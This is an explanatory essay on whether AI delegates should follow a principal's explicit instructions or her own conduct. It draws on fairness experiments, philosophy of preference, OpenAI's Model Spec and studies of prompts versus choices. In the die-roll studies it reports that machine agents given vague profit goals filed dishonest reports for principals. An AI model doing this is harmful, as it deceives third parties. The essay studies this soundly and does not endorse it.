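An adviser who chooses to protect her judgement knowingly gives up a chance to be selfish, so her choice is better evidence of what she endorses than honest advice alone. But she chooses before she is tempted and might disown the choice later. The split among advisers also suggests that principals want different things from an agent. Some may welcome an explicit rule because it holds them to a standard, while others may prefer a vague dial, so an average across both groups would not describe either one.

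### Asking people which choice they stand by

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke one of their rules, participants could reconsider, and many changed the choice to fit the rule. This gives some support to the view that rules express what people endorse. But following these rules didn't require anyone to give money to a stranger, and people may be less willing to stick to a rule that does.

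The main experiments on agents do not settle this question. Köbis and colleagues came close to testing it when they had the same people instruct delegates and do the die-roll task themselves, then asked which they would prefer in future. But a person can prefer to do the task herself and still think her instruction was the better choice, or the reverse.

The missing experiment would need at least two sessions. In one, each participant would respond directly to offers, including one of 3 tickets out of 20. In the other, a week earlier or later, she would program an agent to respond to the same offers. The experimenters would randomize the order so that neither choice always came second.

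Participants whose two answers differed would then see them side by side, with the number of tickets each answer gives each player. The screen would not show which answer was the instruction, because people might otherwise defend whichever one they thought they were supposed to prefer. They would pick one answer or write a third, and their decision would be used in another game with real tickets. They could also keep one answer for the agent and another for themselves.

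That last option matters because someone who believes that an agent changes the game might stand by both answers. She could think it right to accept 3 tickets herself and right for an agent to refuse them. If she had to pick one answer, the experimenters would mistake her choice for a change of mind.

The timing of the question matters just as much. People who choose calmly between two answers on a screen are in much the same position as people who write an instruction, so the procedure could favour the instruction. Half of the participants should therefore decide before they know which offer they will get, and half after they receive a real offer of 3 tickets. If instructions express considered preferences, most people in both groups should pick the instruction. If distance explains the fair instructions, the first group should pick the instruction and the second the direct choice. The experimenters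 could also vary whether anyone else sees the decision, to check whether people care how their choice looks to others.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because only people who answer differently through an agent than in person provide useful data. In de Melo and colleagues' third ticket experiment, the gap between agents and direct play was 15 percentage points. If everyone who differed was stricter through an agent, about 15 people in 100 would give conflicting answers to a low offer, so finding 200 of them would take more than 1,300 participants. If some people were stricter in person, more would give conflicting answers and a smaller sample would be enough.

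## Whether a delegate should follow the instruction or the conduct

Until somebody runs that experiment, delegates have to act without knowing which choice their principals would stand by. Suppose a woman gives a stranger $2 out of $10 when she divides the money herself, but tells her agent to give $4. When the agent has $10 to divide, it should give $4, because she told it to. But suppose it has $30 to divide and can't reach her. Her instruction doesn't cover this case, and the agent knows how she divides money herself.

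| What the agent gives out of $30 | If she thinks in shares | If she thinks in fixed amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Following her instruction | $12 | $4 |
| Following her conduct | $6 | $2 |

An agent can decide to follow the instruction and still misapply it. If she thinks in shares and the agent gives $4, that is less than her own conduct would suggest. The agent therefore needs some idea of what the instruction was for. We assume from here on that she thinks in shares, so the choice is between $12 and $6.

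### Reasons to follow the instruction

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, on which she usually acts, from her ethical preferences, which she has when she is impartial. To be impartial, she can imagine having an equal chance of being anyone her choice affects. Harsanyi argued, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, that ethical preferences, if rational, must rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utility.

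To apply this to the $10, suppose that *x* dollars are worth ln *x* to anybody, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If the woman gives the stranger a weight of *a* and herself a weight of 1 − *a*, she chooses the gift *x* that maximises

(1 − *a*) ln(10 − *x*) + *a* ln *x*,

which is *x* = 10*a*. When she plays directly she acts as if *a* were 0.2, and when she instructs her agent, as if it were 0.4. An impartial person would use 0.5 and give $5. So her instruction still favours herself, but it is closer to her ethical preferences than her conduct is.

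That doesn't yet give the agent a reason to follow it. Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's distinction was an advance, but *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reports his objection that it gives no basis for choosing between the two kinds of preference when they conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. The woman might most like to have a ranking that puts an equal split first, and least like to have the one she follows in direct play. In a 1977 passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he wrote that somebody with no use for distinctions between their interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices "must be a bit of a fool", and complained that economists expect one ordering to describe all four.

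The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar point in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have second-order desires, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. His best-known example is an addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving didn't move him to. If the woman keeps $8 and wishes that generosity moved her more, her instruction carries out that wish, because the agent has no craving to overcome. Gary Watson replied that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and it isn't obvious why it should take priority over the others. The woman's wish to be more generous, for example, might only be a desire to be admired.

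These arguments also count against following many instructions. In the die-roll experiments of Köbis and colleagues, most people who reported their own rolls were honest, but most of those who instructed a machine by setting a dial were not. An agent that assumed instructions express people's ethical preferences would conclude that most people approve of cheating. For those principals, Harsanyi's distinction is probably a reason to follow the conduct rather than the instruction.

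According to the argument from authority, the agent should follow the woman's instruction because she wrote it to tell the agent how to divide money on her behalf, whereas she didn't mean the $2 she gave away as a message to anyone. This holds whichever choice is nobler. Similarly, a lawyer whose client has authorised a settlement of $40,000 doesn't offer $20,000 because the client is frugal in her own spending. If the lawyer did, the client could no longer predict what her instructions would achieve, or correct them when they turned out badly.

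OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a reason to follow the instruction that concerns the developer. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. But deferring to the authority of the person giving instructions protects selfish instructions as much as generous ones. The case for deferring is also weaker when the instruction doesn't cover the situation, and the woman's instruction didn't mention $30.

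### Reasons to follow the conduct

Economists often trust what people do over what they say because acting usually means giving something up. When the woman gives away $2, she is $2 poorer. Someone who writes a generous instruction that will probably never take effect gives up almost nothing.

In this case, though, the agent gives $4 of her money each time it divides $10. Writing the instruction was a choice that cost her money, just as giving $2 herself was, so revealed preference doesn't automatically favour her conduct. It favours her conduct only when the instruction was unlikely to apply, or when she had more at stake in person.

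Another possible reason to follow her conduct is that there are more examples of it. Perhaps she has divided money by hand a hundred times and written one instruction. A hundred observations make it less likely that $2 was a slip, but no less likely that temptation lowered her gift, because she faced the same temptation every time.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), by the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, raises a more basic objection to second-guessing what people choose. It criticises the idea that inside every person is a rational agent whose true preferences economists can recover by removing the person's mistakes. A cafeteria customer might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She may have reasoned well both times, since no rule of good reasoning requires her to want the same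 dessert wherever it stands. Likewise, there may be no fact about how much the woman with the $10 *really* wants to give.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that economists should care about people's opportunities to get whatever they happen to want, rather than what they would want if they reasoned better. This gives only limited support for $2 over $4, because the woman chose both amounts. It does count against an agent that gives $5 on the grounds that a wiser version of her would have. It also implies that she should be free to change the instruction to $2 whenever she likes, without having to show that she has thought about it.

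A defender of idealised preferences can reply that people often ask others to allow for their lapses. Someone who hands her car keys to a friend before a party wants him to ignore her if she asks for them back at midnight. But he doesn't have to guess what her ideal self would say, because she told him beforehand what she wanted.

### How the answer depends on the explanation

If the woman wrote $4 because she had thought about it properly, the agent should extend her reasoning to the new sum and give $12. It should do the same if she gives less in person only because the money tempts her, at least if she sees the temptation as something to resist. But if writing the instruction only made her forget how badly she needed the money, the $2 was the better-informed choice.

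Suppose instead that she chose $4 because her friends would see it. The instruction is then weaker evidence of how much she wants strangers to have. She would probably like the agent to give $12 in public and $6 in private, so an agent that learned only "give two-fifths" would give more in private than she wants.

Someone who wrote a generous instruction out of vanity may still be bound by it. If she told her friends that her agent gives away two-fifths, and they set their own agents to match, she has made a commitment to them. A donor who pledges money to impress his colleagues still owes the money. The agent should therefore give away two-fifths wherever other people are relying on that share, even if it has little reason to be as generous elsewhere.

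If using an agent changes the game, $2 and $4 may both be correct. Perhaps she gives more through her agent because it will meet the same people again and she won't. The agent then has to judge whether the $30 game resembles the one she had in mind, and it might give only $6 to a stranger it will never meet again.

Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to show that people can gain by acting on preferences they don't have. Two players who act as if they most wanted to cooperate with a cooperative partner can earn more than two selfish ones. So a selfish principal may want an unselfish agent, provided she can count on the other side to send one too. If her agent copied her own conduct, she would lose that gain.

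The experiments don't single out one explanation, so the agent can only estimate how likely each one is. Let *p* be the probability that the woman would stand by the share in her instruction, and 1 − *p* the probability that she would stand by her conduct. If she minds an error in proportion to its square, the agent should give the amount *x* that minimises

*p*(12 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)(6 − *x*)²,

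which is *x* = 6 + 6*p*. At even odds it gives $9, which is never exactly what she wants but is never far off. If she minds every error equally, however small, it should pick whichever of $12 and $6 is more likely.

In the squared case, the remaining expected loss is 36*p*(1 − *p*), which is 9 at even odds and 3.24 when the agent is 90 per cent sure. So if the agent can reach her after all, asking her helps most when the evidence is balanced, and may not be worth the interruption when one answer is very likely.

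### The people on the other side

The stranger is better off with $12 than with $6, whatever the woman's reasons were. He therefore has an interest in her delegate being generous, but arguably no right to it, since she doesn't owe a stranger a share of her windfall. The Red Cross had a stronger claim in the tax experiment because the participants did owe it the money. A delegate has a much better reason to refuse an instruction to take what belongs to others than to give more than its principal asked.

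Most people who use delegates will also have to deal with other people's. They can ask which rule they would want all delegates to follow if they didn't know which side they would be on. The philosopher John Rawls called this thought experiment the veil of ignorance. In the $10 game, a person with an even chance of being the giver or the stranger expects $5 on average under any rule. But if *x* dollars are worth ln *x* to her, a rule that divides the money 8 to 2 is as good as a guaranteed $4, while one that divides it 6 to 4 is as good as about $4.90. She would want delegates to follow the more generous instruction, though she would slightly prefer an equal split.

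Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested this kind of reasoning in seven experiments with 6,261 people, reported in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019). Some participants first considered a dilemma as if they could be any of the people involved, then answered the ordinary version. They were more likely than the other participants to choose whatever did the most good overall, including when deciding which of two charities would receive real money.

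*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, applied the idea to software in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants harvested trees in groups where some members had dense fields and others sparse ones. They chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off members first. Those who didn't yet know which field they would get were more likely to choose helping the worst-off, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. They were also more likely to stick to their choice once they knew their position and could gain by changing it.

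That persistence is some evidence that people endorse principles they choose behind the veil. But the two sets of experiments support different principles. If an assistant can add either $6 to the richest member's income or $3 to the poorest member's, it should help the richest member under a principle that favours the greater total, but the poorest under one that favours the worst-off. Someone can also accept either principle as a rule for everybody's delegates and still not want her own delegate to follow it.

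Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found this gap in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In six online surveys, 1,928 Americans considered self-driving cars that would have to kill either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would make this sacrifice, but preferred a car for themselves that would protect its passengers.

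This is nearly the reverse of the case of the woman with the $10, whose agent is more generous than she is. These people wanted their own machine to be less impartial than their principles. The dilemmas were imaginary and the stakes were the participants' lives, so the surveys are weak evidence about small sums. But they show that people may want a selfish delegate even when they think delegates in general should be fair.

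Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring the self-sacrificing cars and said it would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Similarly, if developers make other delegates more generous than their principals want, the principals may go back to acting for themselves, and strangers would get $2 again.

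### Gabriel's list and OpenAI's Model Spec

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things an AI might follow. The table applies his list to the $30.

| What the agent follows | What it gives the stranger |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | $4, if it takes her words literally |
| Her expressed intentions | $12, if she meant two-fifths |
| Her revealed preferences | $6, if only her choices in person count |
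| Her informed preferences | Whatever she would want if she were rational and knew the facts |
| Her interests or well-being | Perhaps nothing, if she needs the money |
| Values, meaning what is morally right according to her or to society | $15, if morality requires an equal split |

Gabriel argues for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, and he discusses the veil of ignorance as one way to find them. This approach would protect the stranger, but it gives little weight to the fact that the money belongs to the woman.

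OpenAI's answer is closer to following expressed intentions. In October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and calls for good judgment where the instructions don't address a situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

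A person's conduct is still evidence of what they want. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants the model to use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. But the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the model must keep what a user has said separate from what it has inferred. An agent that remembers the woman's gifts of $2 may consider them, but it can't treat them as if she had told it to give less.

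The new text also rules out acting on a guess about someone's ideal self. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email she might regret, the model can point this out and help her reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. Sugden could accept most of this, since the user remains free to send the email.

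One of the Spec's examples resembles the 2-or-4-dollar case. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering it immediately would ignore her earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight. The model should ask whether she intends an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

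Her case is easier than the case of the woman with the $10, because she had told the model beforehand how to treat her later impulses. The woman with the $10 never said whether her gifts of $2 were lapses, and the agent can't ask because she is out of reach when the $30 arrives. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations already support their answers. In the $30 game, an agent that followed the Spec would probably give about $12, since the instruction is the clearest signal it has, and tell her afterwards so that she could correct it.

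OpenAI also asks its models to consider people other than the user. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model needs explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects that harm others more than social norms allow. The October revision moved this rule to a level that users can override, which Mowshowitz regrets.

If developers required specific permission for lies as well as side effects, it would matter a great deal in the die-roll task. A principal who set the dial to "maximize profit" would not have permitted any particular false report, so the agent would have to report honestly or ask her whether she wanted it to lie. Many people would presumably say no, but not all, because some principals cheated even when they had to write out each false report themselves.

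## How to ask people what their delegates should do

An agent that can reach its principal can ask her what she wants, but her answer will depend on how it asks. Even a perfect measurement of the gap between what she instructs and how she acts herself would not reveal what she values, though the obvious method is to treat that gap as a measure of temptation.

### Two numbers and three unknowns

Let *v* be the number of tickets that a proposer would stand by after reflection. Suppose that temptation lowers her offer by *t* when she plays directly, and that concern for her image raises it by *m* when she instructs an agent. She then offers *v* − *t* herself and *v* + *m* through the agent. The difference is

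(*v* + *m*) − (*v* − *t*) = *t* + *m*.

Her value *v* has dropped out, leaving only the sum of the two distortions.

De Melo and colleagues found average offers of 6.39 tickets in direct play and 7.22 through an agent, so *t* + *m* is 0.83. Every row of the table fits both averages exactly.

| Temptation lowers direct offers by | Image raises instructed offers by | Offer people would stand by |
|---|---|---|
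| 0.83 | 0 | 7.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 6.79 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 6.39 |
| 3.61 | −2.78 | 10.00 |
| −1.39 | 2.22 | 5.00 |

The first three rows assume that temptation never raises offers and image never lowers them. If that is right, the average value lies between 6.39 and 7.22, and it hardly matters which number a delegate follows. In the fourth row, people would endorse an equal split, but even their instructions offer less, perhaps because an agent makes the recipient seem remote. Here *m* has to cover everything that distorts an instruction, not only image. In the last row, people give more in person than they would endorse. This is plausible because half of these offers came from the ultimatum game, where fear of a refusal can raise them.

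A larger experiment would measure the sum more precisely but couldn't separate it into its parts. Having the same people do both tasks wouldn't separate them either, because each person would supply two numbers for three unknowns. A distortion that affects both tasks equally doesn't change the gap. If everybody adds one ticket to please the researchers, every value in the table is one ticket too high, but the gap is still 0.83.

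In the die-roll experiments, people's instructions were less honest than their own conduct, so at least one distortion must work in the opposite direction. Either the instructions were less honest than their writers' values, or people who reported their own rolls were more honest than they would require themselves to be after reflection. The first seems more likely, because a vague goal lets people avoid spelling out a lie, but the averages alone can't establish it.

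### Choices or a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI learns more from people's choices or from their own description of what they want. American adults made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then had to spend at least a minute writing a prompt that described their preferences, with their choices still in view. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries.

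The researchers gave each participant's first 13 choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the participant's prompt to another, then counted how many of the later choices each copy predicted. A random draw decided whether a participant's bonus came from an agent's decisions or from their own later choices, so participants had good reason to inform both agents well. The analysis covers 267 people and excludes another 29 whose prompts were uninformative or contained pasted text.

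| What the AI received | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over prompts is statistically reliable (p < .001) but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Choices are also quick to collect. Two were enough to match the prompt if they were hard or came from a set designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory.

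People's difficulty seems to be putting their preferences into words. Claude received the same choices and instructions as the participants, and its prompts predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. Its prompts were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for the participants' prompts. When the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote did no better than people's own, but it predicted 74 per cent of choices from Claude's prompts.

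Individual results varied widely around the averages. Choices were the better guide for 46 per cent of participants and prompts for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Prompts did worst for people who broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Such a person might prefer a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complex and so harder to put into words. Something similar may be true of people whose fairness depends on the circumstances, though a lottery experiment can't confirm it.

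Participants also decided whether an agent would work from their choices or their prompt. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the better source, which is not reliably different from chance (p = .133). The sample is small enough that the true figure could be above 60 per cent, so people may have some idea of what works for them. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

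When a person's choices and prompt point to different decisions, the agent's training may determine which one it follows. Claude's predictions from choices and from prompts disagreed in a quarter of cases. Given both sources in those cases, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 followed it 49 per cent of the time when its own predictions disagreed. Ellis and Huang attribute this to how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, which is plausible but hard to establish from two models. Whatever the cause, someone could give two agents identical information and get different decisions, without having told either agent which source to prefer.

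### Why the result doesn't carry over to fairness

Ellis and Huang count an agent as successful if it predicts what a person later does. That makes sense for lotteries, but in a sharing task it would assume that conduct is the right standard, which is the question at issue. The woman in the earlier example gives $2 out of $10 in person but tells her agent to give $4. If researchers test two agents against her next ten gifts in person, the agent that copies her conduct will always be right and the one that follows her instruction will always be wrong. If they test the agents against the next ten instructions she writes, the scores will be reversed. In the notation above, her past and future gifts both equal *v* − *t*, so the first test rewards an agent for learning her temptation along with her values.

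Ellis and Huang note that a person's stated and revealed preferences may differ because of present bias or the wish to give socially desirable answers. They add that the person's true preferences may then be unclear.

Their lotteries also affected nobody else, so participants had little reason to make themselves look kind. The study is therefore a fairly clean test of how much people lose by putting their wishes into words, but it shows little about what concern for image would add.

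The first 13 choices were also closer to instructions by example than to ordinary conduct, because participants knew that the choices would guide an agent and would affect their bonus only through that agent. This probably matters little with lotteries, but Treiman and colleagues found that people refuse more unfair offers when they know they are training an AI. A version about sharing would need a record of choices that people made before they knew an agent would learn from them.

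### When everyone has the same goal

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra fixed participants' goals and studied the prompts they wrote for AI agents that bargained over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 for them to divide. Without a deal, both sides earned nothing. Each participant instructed both a buyer and a seller, and earned a larger bonus the more their agents kept. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their prompts.

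The deals still varied widely. Participants' measured traits explained about 17 per cent of the variation and the text of their prompts about 63 per cent. Altogether, 73 per cent depended on who had written the prompts, according to *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by Imas. Changing the AI model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI to pursue one's goal "machine fluency".

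This makes it risky to infer people's values from what their agents do. Both principals in this experiment wanted as much money as possible, so if one agent splits the $4,000 equally and another keeps $3,600, the second principal may just have written a better prompt, not be less fair. The gap between instruction and conduct therefore becomes *t* + *m* + *e*, where *e* is the error between a person's wishes and the agent's behaviour, and can be positive or negative.

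When people negotiated the same deal in person, the most common outcome was an even split. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, puts the share of even splits at about 35 per cent between people and 14 per cent between agents. Despite this drop, people may have wanted just as much fairness from their agents. In person, someone may propose an even split out of habit or because it is easy to agree on, but that habit affects an agent only if its principal thinks to include it in the instructions. Participants had little reason to include it, since they earned more for tougher deals.

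For sharing tasks, the closest comparison of prompts with choices is still under way. Hua and Innes (2025), in *AI as an Agent*, registered a study in which ChatGPT 5 will make choices for one person that affect another. In a dictator game, for example, they will vary how strongly the prompt favours the dictator and test how far the model responds to evidence that the dictator prefers a fair or a selfish division. They plan to collect 2,000 to 3,000 responses by February 2027. The main outcome is the model's decision, so the study should show how much the prompt and the evidence each affect it, but not which one dictators would want the model to follow.

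Researchers who study sharing through prompts also have to separate what the principal wants from what the model tends to do. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that some language models offer more than half in the ultimatum game. If a principal writes only "be fair" and her agent gives away 12 of 20 tickets, at least the two tickets beyond an equal split may come from the model. Researchers can ask principals what they meant, as Köbis and colleagues did with their die-roll prompts.

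### Six ways to ask

A third measurement can help if it changes one distortion and keeps the others the same. Suppose people's instructions average 8 tickets when others will read them and 7 when nobody will. The audience then accounts for one ticket, and the value is probably closer to 7 than to 8. It could be lower than 7, because people may flatter themselves even in private. The table lists six procedures and the distortions each can and can't detect.

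| Procedure | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Show people their instruction next to their conduct | Slips, and choices they disown on sight | Whether they would answer the same way under temptation |
| Vary who will see the answer | Concern for other people's opinion | Concern for self-image |
| Vary the delay before payment | Temptation by immediate money | Temptation that lasts |
| Ask about specific cases instead of a goal | Requests people make only if they can stay vague | Principled answers given for show |
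| Let people revise after a simulation | Instructions that don't do what the writer meant | Whether a revision comes from learning or temptation |
| Ask again later | Passing moods | Distortions that recur every time |

The first procedure comes closest to asking people what they endorse, and Nielsen and Rehbeck have already used a version of it with lotteries. But it requires a record of what the person did, which an agent can get only by watching its principal or by making her do the task twice. And someone who sees that she wrote "share equally" and then kept 16 tickets may defend the fairer answer out of embarrassment.

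Ellis and Huang's participants could see their choices while they wrote their prompts, but the prompts still predicted less well than the choices did. Seeing the choices is apparently not enough, so the agent should point out the cases where the prompt and the choices disagree. That study had about three such cases in every 13, few enough to ask about one by one.

Varying who sees the answers, as Bénabou and colleagues did in Bonn, is the most direct test of whether people answer fairly to look good. It requires either two groups or two answers from each person, and people have to believe that their private answers really are private. Researchers can use sealed envelopes, but a company whose product stores everything its users type will find it harder to convince them.

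Delay is a less reliable tool. In principle, the difference between what people give now and what they promise to give later would roughly estimate *t*. But experiments on giving later have produced conflicting results, and a pause can also weaken anger or sympathy. If offers rise after a delay, an experimenter therefore can't be sure what the delay removed. The wait also makes a study longer and more expensive, because some participants won't come back.

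The case for specific questions is stronger. In the die-roll experiments, far more people cheated when they set a goal than when they wrote a rule for each number. Ellis and Huang add that the choice of cases matters, because the AI learned more from hard choices than from easy ones. For the ticket games, this means asking about offers of 4, 5 or 6, where people disagree, rather than an offer of 10. The questions should also vary the total, to show whether a principal thinks in shares or in fixed amounts. Answering them takes the principal a few minutes, and some cases will always be missing.

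Simulations are easy to run when the delegate is software, and they address the *e* in the algebra. A principal who wrote "be fair" would see her agent give away 12 tickets and could tell it to stop at 10. Imas and colleagues let participants run as many simulations as they wanted, and differences between people remained. Their slides show no comparison group without simulations, so we can't tell from them how much the practice helped.

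People may also fail to notice that a result is poor. In Project Deal, an experiment that Anthropic ran among its own employees, AI models of different strength negotiated for people in a marketplace. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* reports that users did not notice when their outcomes were poorer. A simulation should therefore show people what other instructions would have achieved alongside the results of their own. In sharing tasks, however, seeing how much more she could have kept tempts a principal again. The safest design would show her the simulated divisions before telling her which side she will be on.

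Asking a principal again later is little trouble beyond the interruption, and it guards against holding her to an instruction she wrote in a bad mood. But her experiences in between can also change her answer. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who had dealt with an artificial agent often changed, sometimes dramatically, which negotiating tactics they endorsed for a representative. If a principal becomes harsher after a month, she may have learned how others behave or may only resent her last opponent, so the agent should ask why. An unchanged answer is limited evidence of what she really wants, because someone who wants to seem generous in March will probably want to seem generous in April, and she may also remember what she wrote.

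People may not choose well when they decide for themselves how an agent should learn what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, they could barely tell whether a prompt or their own choices described them better. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people bargained over coloured chips. They preferred an AI that recommended moves, but they earned most when they could hand their moves over to one. (Groups that could do so also earned more than groups without AI, but that difference wasn't significant after correction, at p = .10.) Their preference wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some may have been willing to earn less to stay in control. A developer could respect that wish and still collect both a prompt and a few hard choices, then ask the principal about the cases where they conflict.
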